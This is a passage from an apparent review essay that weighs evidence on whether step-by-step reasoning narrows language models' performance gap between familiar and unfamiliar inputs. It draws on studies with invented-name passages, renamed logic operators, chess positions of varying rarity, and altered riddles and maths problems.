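| Inference | 7.4 | 15.7 |

Think lost about four times as much as Instruct on temporal questions and half as much on inference questions. If writing steps generally made a model rely less on familiar content, Think should have lost less on both. None of the other eight models lost more than 7.4 points on temporal questions, so the large drop may be specific to Think.

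On the Velanthor question, Think found both dates, then wrote that 1949 might be a typo before accepting it and correctly answering 11. Instruct, which wrote no steps, answered 9. QwQ-32B's reasoning contained similar doubts about decoded nonsense. Such doubts are one way that invented dates could lead to wrong answers, but a single chain with a correct answer doesn't show whether they caused Think's errors.

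The comparison shows that a model trained to reason can be far more accurate without having a smaller familiarity gap. It can't show what the written steps contribute, because the two models were also trained differently. To find out, the researchers would need to ask Instruct to write steps or prevent Think from writing them.

### More reasoning from the same model

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, allows a cleaner comparison because its reasoning effort can be adjusted without changing its parameters. The researchers ran it on all 1,200 questions and their invented versions at three levels of reasoning effort.

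| Reasoning effort | Real passages | Invented passages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 points |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 points |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 points |

Moving from low to medium effort raised accuracy on both kinds of passage, but slightly more on the real ones. Moving from medium to high lowered both scores by about 1.6 points. The gap between the two kinds was significant at every setting, but its size did not differ significantly between settings.

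This test isolates the effect of additional reasoning in one model and provides no evidence that it narrows the gap. The 95% interval around each gap extends about 1.5 points either way, so the test could have missed a modest change in either direction. All three settings also included some reasoning, so if the first few steps make most of the difference, comparing these settings would not reveal it.

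### Do models repeat the real-world answer?

A model that used facts about France from its training instead of the invented passage would answer 14 to the Velanthor question. The researchers call the frequency of such mistakes the shortcut rate, and measured it by checking how many wrong answers on invented passages matched the answer to the real version. On reasoning questions, the rate ranged from 1.0% for OLMo-3-7B-Think to 3.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Instruct's wrong answer of 9 is therefore typical, since it doesn't match the real-world answer.

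A low rate is unsurprising when nothing in the passage mentions France, so the researchers also tested four models on passages that kept the real names but changed the dates and numbers. The shortcut rate was still only 2.0% to 3.2%, much lower than it should have been if the models usually answered from memory when they saw a real name.

The true share of wrong answers that repeat real facts may be somewhat higher than these rates. The researchers say that, in the test with real names, they averaged the rate over questions and counted a question as zero if the model never got it wrong. They seem to have calculated the main figures the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has a rate of 1.0% on extractive questions from 41 wrong answers, but even one match among 41 would be 2.4%. With ten versions of each question, the true share on reasoning questions could be at most about 19% for Claude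 Sonnet 4.6 and 15% for any other model, so most errors would still have another cause.

So copying remembered answers isn't the main reason models fail on invented passages. Memory could still help on real passages in less direct ways, such as by confirming a date the model has already found in the text.

The researchers looked for other explanations but found no clear one. They used infini-gram to count how often the real names occurred in OLMo 3's training text, and compared the counts with Think's gap on each passage. The correlation was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03, so the gap was no larger on passages with more common names. All the passages have famous subjects, though, so this test is weak evidence about obscure ones.

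It's also unclear whether names or numbers matter more. On questions whose answer stayed the same, changing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.8 points and Qwen3.5 35B's by 1.7. Changing only the dates and numbers lowered OLMo's accuracy by 0.6 points and Qwen's by 4.5.

A mix of real and invented details seems to be slightly harder for models than entirely invented details. For six of the seven models in this test, accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced between 50% and 80% of the details, and it was 0.4 to 0.9 points higher when they replaced all of them. The swapped symbols in Thimmaiah and colleagues' programs had a similar but much stronger effect. In both cases, the input contradicts something the model has learned.

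### Logical operators with new names

Rao and colleagues' logic problems apply the same idea to rules that the prompt can define in full. Each problem is a chain of true and false values joined by one operator, either a familiar one (AND, OR, XOR or IF-THEN) or one of five with invented names:

| Operator | When the result is true |
|---|---|
| BLIF | The first value is true and the second is false |
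| TARN | Both values are false |
| QUEX | In every case except when the first value is false and the second is true |
| DREM | Both values are the same |
| ZENT | Exactly one value is true |

Suppose A is true, B is false and C is true. The problem is (A BLIF B) BLIF C. The first step gives true, because A is true and B is false. The next step is true BLIF true, which gives false.

Only the names of these functions are new. TARN and DREM, for instance, are the standard functions NOR and XNOR. ZENT is a useful control because it is the same function as XOR, so any difference in results between the two must come from the name or from chance.

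Rao and colleagues tested five models on chains of up to ten operations, with 50 problems for each operator at each length. The ordinary models could write up to 2,048 tokens for chains of up to five operations and 4,096 for longer ones. The reasoning models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, could write twice as many. The table compares the four familiar operators with BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM.

| Model | Five operations: familiar | Five operations: new | Ten operations: familiar | Ten operations: new |
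|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% | 87.5% | 94.0% | 76.5% |

Three of the five models did about equally well on both kinds of operator. QwQ-32B had a 6-point gap at five operations but none at ten. Only Llama had lasting trouble with new operators, with a gap of 11 points at five operations and 28 points at eight and nine.

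Llama's mistakes on long chains often came from answering without writing out steps. With nine QUEX operations, it was right 40% of the time, and its right answers averaged 340 tokens, compared with 2 for its wrong ones. Llama wasn't told when to write steps, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the gap came from problems where it didn't write any.

When Rao and colleagues limited replies to 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% with XOR and 44% with ZENT on chains of five operations. The limit had cut off many of the ZENT replies before they reached an answer. When the limit was 2,048 tokens, the ZENT score rose to 100%. Models write more when an operator is new, so a strict limit can create a gap between familiar and new operators that has nothing to do with how well a model reasons.

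### What steps changed for GPT-4o

The standard prompt asked for only "True" or "False". GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning anyway on most longer chains, but it often gave very short answers when there were just two operations. Rao and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they explicitly asked for steps, with 30 problems for each operator. These are the results for two operations:

| Operator | Standard prompt | With steps |
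|---|---|---|
| AND | 100% | 100% |
| OR | 100% | 100% |
| BLIF | 87% | 100% |
| TARN | 33% | 100% |

On average, the gap between the familiar pair and the new pair fell from 40 points to zero. But difficulty probably explains part of the original gap. A chain of ANDs is true only if every value is true, so a model can answer without working through it in order. TARN has no such simple rule. In the main experiment, GPT-4o scored only 62% with both XOR and IF-THEN when it answered in a single token, even though both are familiar. It scored 96% with BLIF, which has a new name but gives false in three cases out of four.

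XOR and ZENT are equally difficult, and here the new name helped. On chains of two operations, GPT-4o scored 62% with XOR and 82% with ZENT. It used one token on each XOR problem and an average of 52 on each ZENT problem. The familiar name seems to have led the model to answer quickly and often wrongly.

Rao and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between XOR and ZENT for any model at five operations. At two operations, however, QwQ-32B scored 98% with XOR and 74% with ZENT, and at three it scored 100% and 82%. A new name can therefore lower accuracy even for a reasoning model, though this difference had disappeared by four operations.

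Rao and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers matched those of a familiar operator. At two operations, all 14 of Claude's mistakes with DREM matched the answer for AND. At three to five operations, the wrong answers tended to match XOR instead. They take this as a sign that models fall back on familiar operators, but the evidence is weak because only two answers are possible. DREM is the opposite of XOR, so in a chain with an odd number of operations, every wrong DREM answer matches XOR. A chain of ANDs is usually false, so if Claude answered "False" too often, about three quarters of its mistakes at two operations would match AND.

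### Correct steps, wrong answer

Claude Sonnet 4 answered "False" too often on longer chains. On chains of seven operations, it gave 31 wrong answers after correct steps, and each time it answered "False" although the steps had ended in true. Ten of these mistakes involved ZENT, eight DREM, eight IF-THEN and five TARN.

Models had little trouble reading the result off the steps when that was all they had to do. Rao and colleagues showed them the 31 chains in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude got all 31 right, and GPT-4o got 30. In a separate set of 300 problems, Claude made 34 mistakes of the same kind with the standard prompt and none when the prompt told it to look up the matching row of the operator's table at each step.

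GPT-4 also departed from correct steps when it decoded ciphers, but it did so in favor of familiar words. Familiarity explains less of Claude's mistakes here. Claude made ten mistakes with ZENT and none with XOR, although they are the same function, which suggests that the name mattered. But in the separate set, it made the most mistakes with IF-THEN, a familiar operator. The mistakes also mostly disappeared in chains of eight operations. Rao and colleagues suggest that Claude may become more careful with longer chains, but they did not test this.

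### Why one gap lasts and the other closes

The two studies differ in how much a familiar name can help the model. Recognizing the word XOR doesn't help when the problem includes the full definition, so a model that looks up each row can do just as well with ZENT. A real name in a passage lets the model use background knowledge. A model that has learned French history can easily tell the Fourth Republic from the Fifth, but writing steps about Velanthor won't supply the same knowledge.

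The logic problems are also easier. GPT-4o and o3-mini made almost no mistakes on chains of three or more operations, so any gap had to be small. Llama made more mistakes and did have a gap. The ban on explanations in *MemoReason* is a less likely reason for the difference, because GPT-OSS-20B still had a gap when it reasoned before answering.

How researchers create the two versions may also matter. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents, one with real names and one with invented names and shifted dates. They asked questions that require facts from several documents, such as who an actor's birth city was named after. In one test, they supplied all the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones, and asked the models to reason before answering. They scored each answer out of 100 by how closely its words matched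 the correct answer.

| Model | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.4 | 76.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.6 | 82.8 |

All four models did better with invented names, including the two GPT-OSS models that had done worse with them in *MemoReason*. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts distract a model from the documents it is given.

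Another explanation is that the two studies converted names in opposite directions. *MemoReason* started with real passages and replaced the names with invented ones. For *SynthWorlds*, Gu and colleagues had a model write documents and questions with invented names, then put in the real ones. In both studies, the models tended to do worse on the converted version. Converted text may be slightly less natural or less consistent, which would lower scores on invented names in *MemoReason* and on real names in *SynthWorlds*. The real passages in *MemoReason* were also mostly Wikipedia text that the models had probably read in training, whereas the documents in *SynthWorlds* were new in both versions.

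Real names helped again when models had to find the information themselves. In another test by Gu and colleagues, models had to get from one page to another by following links. With the full text of each page available, Kimi-K2-Instruct succeeded 17.8 percentage points more often with real names than with invented ones, and the reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking 16.9 points more often. The prompt asked both models to write out their thoughts, so the comparison shows the effect of training to reason, which barely changed the gap.

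Models also used remembered facts in their written thoughts. When they could see only the links, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page in 48% of its steps with real names, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 60%. In one case, a model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area noted that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably lead there. This reasoning is sensible, but it depends on familiar facts, so a model can't do the same with an invented city.

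Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap between real and invented names when it helped a model find missing information. In a version of the question test where models had to search for the documents, GPT-5-mini scored 49.8 with real names and 24.4 with invented ones after a single search. When it could alternate between reasoning and searching, it scored 54.3 and 38.1, reducing the gap from 25.4 points to 16.2. Gemini 2.0 Flash's gap fell from 20.1 points to 8.5. Both models improved on both kinds of name, so the gaps shrank because scores rose more with invented names. The prompts asked for reasoning in both conditions, so the benefit came from using it to guide further searches. For GPT-5-mini, the share of needed documents it found rose from 45.0% to 52.2% with invented names, but only from 56.1% to 58.9% with real ones.

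## Common, uncommon and random chess positions

Chess lets researchers vary how familiar a problem is without seeing a model's training text. Every game starts from the same position, so strong players have reached some opening positions thousands of times, and much has been written about them. But about 10⁴³ positions are possible, all governed by the same rules, and a game can reach a new one within ten moves or so.

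Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions:

- The well-known positions come from openings. Each one occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- The uncommon positions come from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start. None of them is in the database, but they still have most of their pieces and look something like ordinary openings.
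- For the random positions, a program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many of these could never arise in a real game.

The models received each position in FEN, a standard notation that lists the board row by row in a single line of text. They had to reply with the best move and then a justification of up to three sentences. Since the move came first, the justification could not help a model choose it.

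For the main comparison, Pleiss and colleagues ran GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at minimal and moderate reasoning effort. At minimal effort, the model answers almost directly, though it may still do a little reasoning.

### Centipawn loss

A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, can rate a position in centipawns from the point of view of the player about to move. The centipawn loss of a move is how much it lowers that rating:

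loss = min(max(0, rating before − rating after), 1000).

The best move has a loss of 0. A move with a loss under 10 is about as good as Stockfish's choice, and one with a loss well over 100 is a blunder. The maximum loss is 1,000.

An illegal move scores 1,000, the same as getting checkmated. This penalty has a large effect because GPT-5 at minimal effort made illegal moves in about two thirds of the random positions. A program that picked legal moves at random, and so never incurred the penalty, had a lower average loss than GPT-5 on both the uncommon and the random positions.

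One of the random positions shows how the scoring works. White is in check, meaning that Black is attacking the white king and White must deal with the attack at once. Stockfish moves the king to safety and keeps a winning advantage. At minimal effort, GPT-5 chose a knight capture that left the king in check, which is illegal and is scored as a loss of 1,000. At moderate effort, it answered the check with a legal capture, but the move gave up the winning advantage and was scored as a loss of 992. The two scores are almost the same, although only the first move was illegal.

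### Smaller losses everywhere

Moderate effort greatly reduced the loss in all three groups. The table gives the average loss in centipawns. Some of the averages are calculated from the percentages that Pleiss and colleagues report.

| Positions | Minimal effort | Moderate effort | Reduction | Tokens at moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 51 | 12 | 77.24% | 3,426 |
| Uncommon | 493 | 72 | 85.3% | 11,800 |
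| Random | 846 | 299 | 64.69% | 16,953 |

GPT-5 wrote about five times as much on the random positions as on the well-known ones, much as o1 wrote more on some rare tasks. GPT-5 still played the random positions badly, with a loss of 299, which is like giving away a knight or a bishop with every move.

Whether the familiarity gap shrank depends on how you measure it. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning widened the gap, because the ratio of the loss on random positions to the loss on well-known ones rose from about 16 at minimal effort to about 25 at moderate effort. But the difference between the two losses fell from about 795 centipawns to 287.

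The ratio is also sensitive to small changes because its denominator is very small. A single illegal move among the 500 well-known positions adds 2 centipawns to an average of 12. The standard deviations that Pleiss and colleagues report imply a 95% interval of about 18 to 37 for the ratio at moderate effort. The ratio at minimal effort is also uncertain, so some of the increase in the ratio could be due to chance, but the fall in the difference is far too large to be explained by chance.

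Each model gave its move in two notations, and Pleiss and colleagues scored the move in the second notation separately, with a shallower Stockfish search. This table compares those scores for random and well-known positions, which helps explain where the changes came from.

| Measure | Minimal effort | Moderate effort |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, all moves: ratio | 15 | 31 |
| Loss, all moves: difference | 783 | 278 |
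| Loss, legal moves only: ratio | 20 | 20 |
| Loss, legal moves only: difference | 511 | 177 |
| Illegal moves: difference | 62 points | 12.4 points |

The ratio did not widen when illegal moves were left out, so the ratio for all moves widened because of how illegal moves were counted in the average. At moderate effort, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in well-known positions, which brought the loss there close to zero, but 12.4% of its moves in random positions were still illegal, and each counted as a loss of 1,000. The legal-only figures may not be fully comparable across effort levels either, because they cover 35% of the random positions at minimal effort and 87.6% at moderate effort, and the added positions may be harder.

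The results for the uncommon positions are easier to interpret. Reasoning narrowed the gap between them and the well-known positions on every measure, even though none of the uncommon positions was in the database. Their loss fell from about 10 times that of the well-known positions to about 6 times, the difference in loss fell from about 441 centipawns to 61, and illegal moves disappeared.

### Gain per 1,000 tokens

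Pleiss and colleagues also calculate the percentage reduction in loss per 1,000 tokens. It is 22.54% for well-known positions (77.24 / 3.426), 7.23% for uncommon ones and 3.82% for random ones. They take the decline as a sign that reasoning becomes less useful as positions become less familiar.

They call this a marginal gain, but it is an average over the whole chain. The marginal gain would be how much the next 1,000 tokens cut the loss. Suppose the first 4,000 tokens of a chain cut the loss by 60 percentage points and the next 13,000 cut it by another 5. The average is 3.8 points per 1,000 tokens, but the early tokens cut the loss by 15 points per 1,000 and the late ones by 0.4. A model that kept going long after it had settled on a move would have a low average even if its reasoning had worked well.

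Measuring the marginal gain from reasoning would require testing models at several levels of effort, or cutting off their reasoning chains at different lengths. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from whole games that models played against an opponent that moved at random. For four reasoning models, scores rose by up to 15% from low to medium effort and by up to 20% from low to high. This suggests that the first increase in effort helps more than the second, although the two maximums may come from different models and the best models were already winning nearly every game. The scores also don't distinguish familiar positions from unfamiliar ones.

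The calculation has a further problem because a percentage reduction can't exceed 100%. GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens on the random positions, so even if it had found the best move in every one, its gain would have been only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens (100 / 16.953). That is about a quarter of the figure for well-known positions.

The order is different when loss is measured in centipawns. Loss fell by about 12 centipawns per 1,000 reasoning tokens in well-known positions, 36 in uncommon ones and 32 in random ones. This comparison favors the unfamiliar positions because they had much more loss to remove. GPT-5 also controlled how long it reasoned, and probably wrote more when a position was hard, so neither measure shows what a fixed amount of extra reasoning would do.

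### Does reasoning mainly amplify memorisation?

Pleiss and colleagues conclude from the gain per token that chains of thought act "primarily as amplifiers of memorization", though in their discussion they call this a hypothesis that fits the data. On this view, the written steps help a model find and clean up patterns it has already learned, but seldom help it work out a move from the rules.

One of the well-known positions, from the Ruy López, one of the oldest openings, fits this view. At minimal effort, GPT-5 chose a recognised but slightly inferior reply, with a loss of 43. At moderate effort, it chose the most famous reply, with a loss of 13. Reasoning may have only replaced one memorised move with a better one here.

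The overall results fit less well with the view that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised moves. If it did, the largest proportional gain should have been in the openings, where GPT-5 had the most memorised moves to draw on, but it was in the uncommon positions. Pleiss and colleagues expected those positions to test a mixture of recall and generalisation, since a player can still use general knowledge about openings in them. Someone could defend the view by saying that reasoning amplifies this looser kind of memory, but it would then be hard to say what result would count against the view, because almost any good move resembles something in an earlier game.

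From GPT-4o to GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, loss fell by 69.92% in well-known positions but by only 5.73% in random ones. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort cut loss by 77.24% in well-known positions and by 64.69% in random ones. More reasoning therefore helped with both kinds of position, whereas the changes between generations helped almost exclusively with familiar ones.

Random positions are also harder for reasons unrelated to training text. In an opening, many moves are acceptable, and a legal move picked at random loses only about 100 centipawns. When pieces stand on random squares, several may be under attack at once, and the wrong move can lose a queen. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess only by playing itself, had a loss of 4 centipawns in its best group and 54 in its worst. The ratio between groups can therefore be large even for a very strong player, but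 random boards may also be unfamiliar to Leela, so this result does not separate difficulty from familiarity.

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They argue that it is impossible to build positions that are unfamiliar but otherwise like familiar ones, because an unusual structure is what makes a chess position unfamiliar. As a partial solution, they suggest that future work could find rare positions from playable games and match them to common ones by material and number of legal moves.

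There was no human comparison either, and people also play better in familiar positions. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) reports that expert players solved problems from the openings they specialised in about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. These experts could reason about chess, so a drop in move quality on unfamiliar boards doesn't prove that a language model can't.

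### Illegal moves

The illegal moves are stronger evidence, as Pleiss and colleagues note. An unfamiliar position may make a good move harder to find, but it doesn't change how the pieces move. A player who knows the rules should therefore need more time in a random position but not break the rules more often. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices had to spot checks on boards that showed the pieces either as the usual symbols or as letters. The letters slowed people down, but errors stayed below 1%. That task was much simpler than choosing a move, and it changed how the pieces looked rather than where they stood.

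Models at their lowest reasoning settings did far worse. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of well-known positions, 8.2% of uncommon ones and 51.6% of random ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The 72.0% is inflated because in 200 of the 500 random positions Claude reasoned in plain text, against instructions, and hit the 1,024-token limit. Excluding the replies that were cut off, its rate was 54.3%.

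However, the player to move was in check in 54.0% of the random positions, compared with 3.4% of the uncommon positions and 0.4% of the well-known ones. Being in check makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. At moderate effort, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and in 0.9% of those without one. Nearly all of its remaining illegal moves were therefore failures to deal with a check. In random positions without a check, it followed the rules almost as reliably as in the openings.

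Checks don't fully explain why the models made more illegal moves in random positions than in uncommon ones. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o made illegal moves in 32.7% of uncommon ones and 51.7% of random ones. GPT-5 at moderate effort made no illegal moves in the 17 uncommon positions with a check. If its error rate there had been 21.9%, as on the random boards, the chance of no errors in 17 positions would have been under 2%. Something else about the random boards, perhaps their unfamiliarity or the number of pieces attacking from odd places, made checks harder to handle.

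A model may also misread the board before it applies any rule. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) found that GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented pieces when reading a position in FEN, even with reasoning turned on. Models did significantly better when the prompt also listed where every piece stood. Random positions produce unusual lines of text, which a model may split into less familiar tokens, so some of the illegal moves could be legal on the board as the model misread it. Such a misreading would still be a familiarity effect, but a different failure from not knowing how to apply the rules. Pleiss and colleagues did not try other ways of describing the board.

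Wen and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which answered 44.0% of their chess questions correctly without reasoning and 79.3% with it. On questions about basic rules, such as listing the legal moves in a position from a real game, it reached 97% with reasoning. So GPT-5 seems to have learned the rules, and reasoning seems to help it apply them.

### Small models trained on chess

Some much smaller models follow the rules on strange boards without writing any steps. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the same type of neural network as a large language model, on more than 500 million positions, each labelled with the move that Stockfish chose. The model reads only FEN and replies with only a move. They removed from the training data every position where a player had more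 pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. Then they tested the model on such positions, among others.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
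| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model almost always made a legal move, but it agreed with Stockfish much less often on the unusual boards. Some of that drop occurs because a starting position offers several good moves, so two good players will often choose differently. In Chess960, 88.8% of the model's moves were among Stockfish's top ten. Having several good moves is a less likely explanation on the boards full of knights and rooks, where only 13.8% of the model's moves were in the top ten.

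Whole games show a similar gap between following the rules and playing strategically. On the chess site Lichess, the model's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it made legal moves 96% of the time but was rated only 1178.

This result shows that a network of this type can apply the rules to an unfamiliar board without reasoning in steps, if its training included enough chess. That weakens one explanation of GPT-5's illegal moves, that such networks need step-by-step reasoning to play legally on unfamiliar boards. But these boards were easier to play legally than those of Pleiss and colleagues. On the most extreme ones, Black had only a king, which can never give check, so the model never had to respond to a check. On a separate set of unusual puzzles, the model made only four illegal moves, all with a pinned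 piece, one that has to stay put because it shields the king. Both kinds of model seem to have trouble with attacks on the king.

The range of positions in the training data also matters. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three versions of a 25-million-parameter model and tested them on puzzles that can be won by force within three moves. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time. The version trained on positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker copies of itself did so only 28.3% of the time, although the rules in its training games were the same. It trained on just 54,681 positions, so its failure may be due to the small amount of data as well as the kind of positions. Neither study compares answers with and without written steps, so they can't show what reasoning adds. They do show that a model can learn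 to follow the rules in positions far from those it trained on, but can also break them in positions quite similar to its training data.

### New results in mathematics

Pleiss and colleagues think their results may reflect a general weakness, and that neither newer models nor added reasoning reliably extends what models can do beyond their training data. They leave open whether this applies to fields where developers train models heavily, such as mathematics, where models have recently produced new results.

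On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space that respect addition and scaling and never stretch anything beyond a fixed factor. The question is whether every such operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space (a closed subspace other than the single point zero) into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. For the audit, Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal version of the proof from scratch, and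 three separate proof checkers accepted it.

Nobody had found this answer before, so no model could have copied it from its training text. That rules out the strongest version of the claim, that models can only return what they have already seen. It is less of a problem for the weaker version, which is about reliability, because one success doesn't show how often a model fails on similar problems. GPT-5 also found some excellent moves in chess positions that nobody had played before.

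A new proof can also make heavy use of familiar material. Go Check Yourself describes the operator as built from stacked blocks that shift things along, and shifts are among the most studied operators in this field. The result may be a new combination of known parts, as 7 × 26 is for a model that has learned the one-digit products, though the proof is far harder. It may be closer to an uncommon chess position than to a random one, and reasoning helped GPT-5 most in uncommon positions.

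The proof also can't show what the written reasoning contributed. Anthropic's model was not the one that Pleiss and colleagues tested, and its result includes neither a second attempt at the same problem with reasoning turned off nor a matched problem with a well-known solution. Without those comparisons, we can't measure a familiarity gap or tell whether reasoning changed it.

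## Well-known puzzles and exam questions with a detail changed

Unlike a chess position with its pieces on random squares, a famous riddle with one word changed still looks familiar, but the memorized answer is now wrong. A model that relies on memory should tend to give that answer.

In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which needs no trick because Monday is the day after Sunday. A model that still answers that the day is a horse's name is repeating the solution to the original riddle without accounting for the change.

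*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 30 pairs of riddles like this one, ten times each. On average, the models got 84.9% of the originals right and 50.7% of the altered versions. All nine did worse on the altered versions. Accuracy fell most for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and least for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that wasn't there.

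Memory seems to have caused many of these errors. Given the first 40% of an original riddle, some models could continue it almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. In *MemoReason*, by contrast, wrong answers rarely repeated real-world facts, but its invented passages don't resemble one famous question the way an altered riddle does.

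The 100 people who tried the riddles showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. The researchers left out responses from anyone who already knew the riddle, so this doesn't show that people are better at resisting a remembered answer.

The models had to give an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers report that no model used a reasoning mode, but they explicitly turned it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. The 34-point gap therefore comes mostly or entirely from direct answers, and it doesn't show what a longer chain of thought would do.

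### Reasoning switched on and off

Jang, Kim and colleagues (*Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, 2025) tested the same models with reasoning on and off, using 164 altered problems. Eighty are puzzles based on ten famous ideas. One asks how to measure exactly 3 gallons of water with a 3-gallon, a 5-gallon, a 4-gallon and a 2-gallon jug, and the answer is to fill the 3-gallon jug. The other 84 are maths problems, 34 from the AIME, an American school competition, and 50 from the MATH500 test set. The table shows accuracy for the four models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

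| Model | Puzzles: off | Puzzles: on | AIME: off | AIME: on | MATH500: off | MATH500: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% | 47.1% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% | 53.5% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 36.0% | 32.0% |

Accuracy was lower with reasoning in all 12 comparisons. Each score has a margin of error of 3 to 8 points, so Gemini's declines and Claude's decline in maths could be due to chance. Claude and both Qwen models had much larger declines on the puzzles, but the puzzle scores are less certain than their margins indicate, because a model that mishandles one of the ten ideas behind the puzzles can get several wrong at once.

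The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step in both modes, so the models could write steps even with reasoning mode off. The table therefore compares ordinary chains of thought with the longer ones that reasoning mode produces.

Jang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on the original maths problems. They cut off its reasoning after a set number of tokens and had it answer with what it had worked out so far. The table shows the scores on both sets of problems and the familiarity gap at each cutoff.

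| Cutoff (AIME / MATH500) | AIME: original | AIME: altered | Gap | MATH500: original | MATH500: altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 / 2,000 tokens | 28.7% | 51.5% | −22.8 | 68.0% | 42.0% | 26.0 |
| 6,000 / 4,000 tokens | 50.0% | 39.7% | 10.3 | 76.5% | 36.0% | 40.5 |
| 10,000 / 6,000 tokens | 57.4% | 36.0% | 21.3 | 81.0% | 34.0% | 47.0 |
| None | 72.8% | 29.6% | 43.2 | 85.5% | 30.6% | 54.9 |

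As Qwen reasoned for longer, it got better at the original problems and worse at the altered ones. The accuracy gap between them was 66 points larger on AIME and 29 points larger on MATH500 with no limit on reasoning than with the shortest limit. Much of that increase is due to the original problems being harder. An original AIME problem can take a long calculation that a model can't finish in 2,000 tokens, while many of the altered problems take only a few lines. But this difference in difficulty doesn't explain why accuracy on the altered problems fell.

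Mistakes in the answer key might explain some of that fall. Jang and colleagues print six of their altered maths problems as samples, and three have faulty answers:

- One asks for every x that makes (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) equal to 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is right.
- Another uses each of the numbers 1 to 9 once, for the letters a to i, with the first six letters standing for consecutive numbers. It asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / (ghi). The key gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) / (7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84.
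- The third asks for the smallest value of a + b when b can be any number above 1, so there is no smallest value.

A model that reasons for longer is more likely to notice that −1 doesn't work, and its correct answer would then be marked wrong because it doesn't match the key. The answers to the four sample puzzles are all correct, so the puzzles are better evidence than the maths problems.

### Questions that sound like famous paradoxes

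Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found a similar decline on 812 questions they wrote to sound like famous paradoxes but have trivial answers. One is based on the birthday paradox, the fact that two people in a group of 23 will probably share a birthday. The model is told that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and is asked how many rooms there are (the answer is 1).

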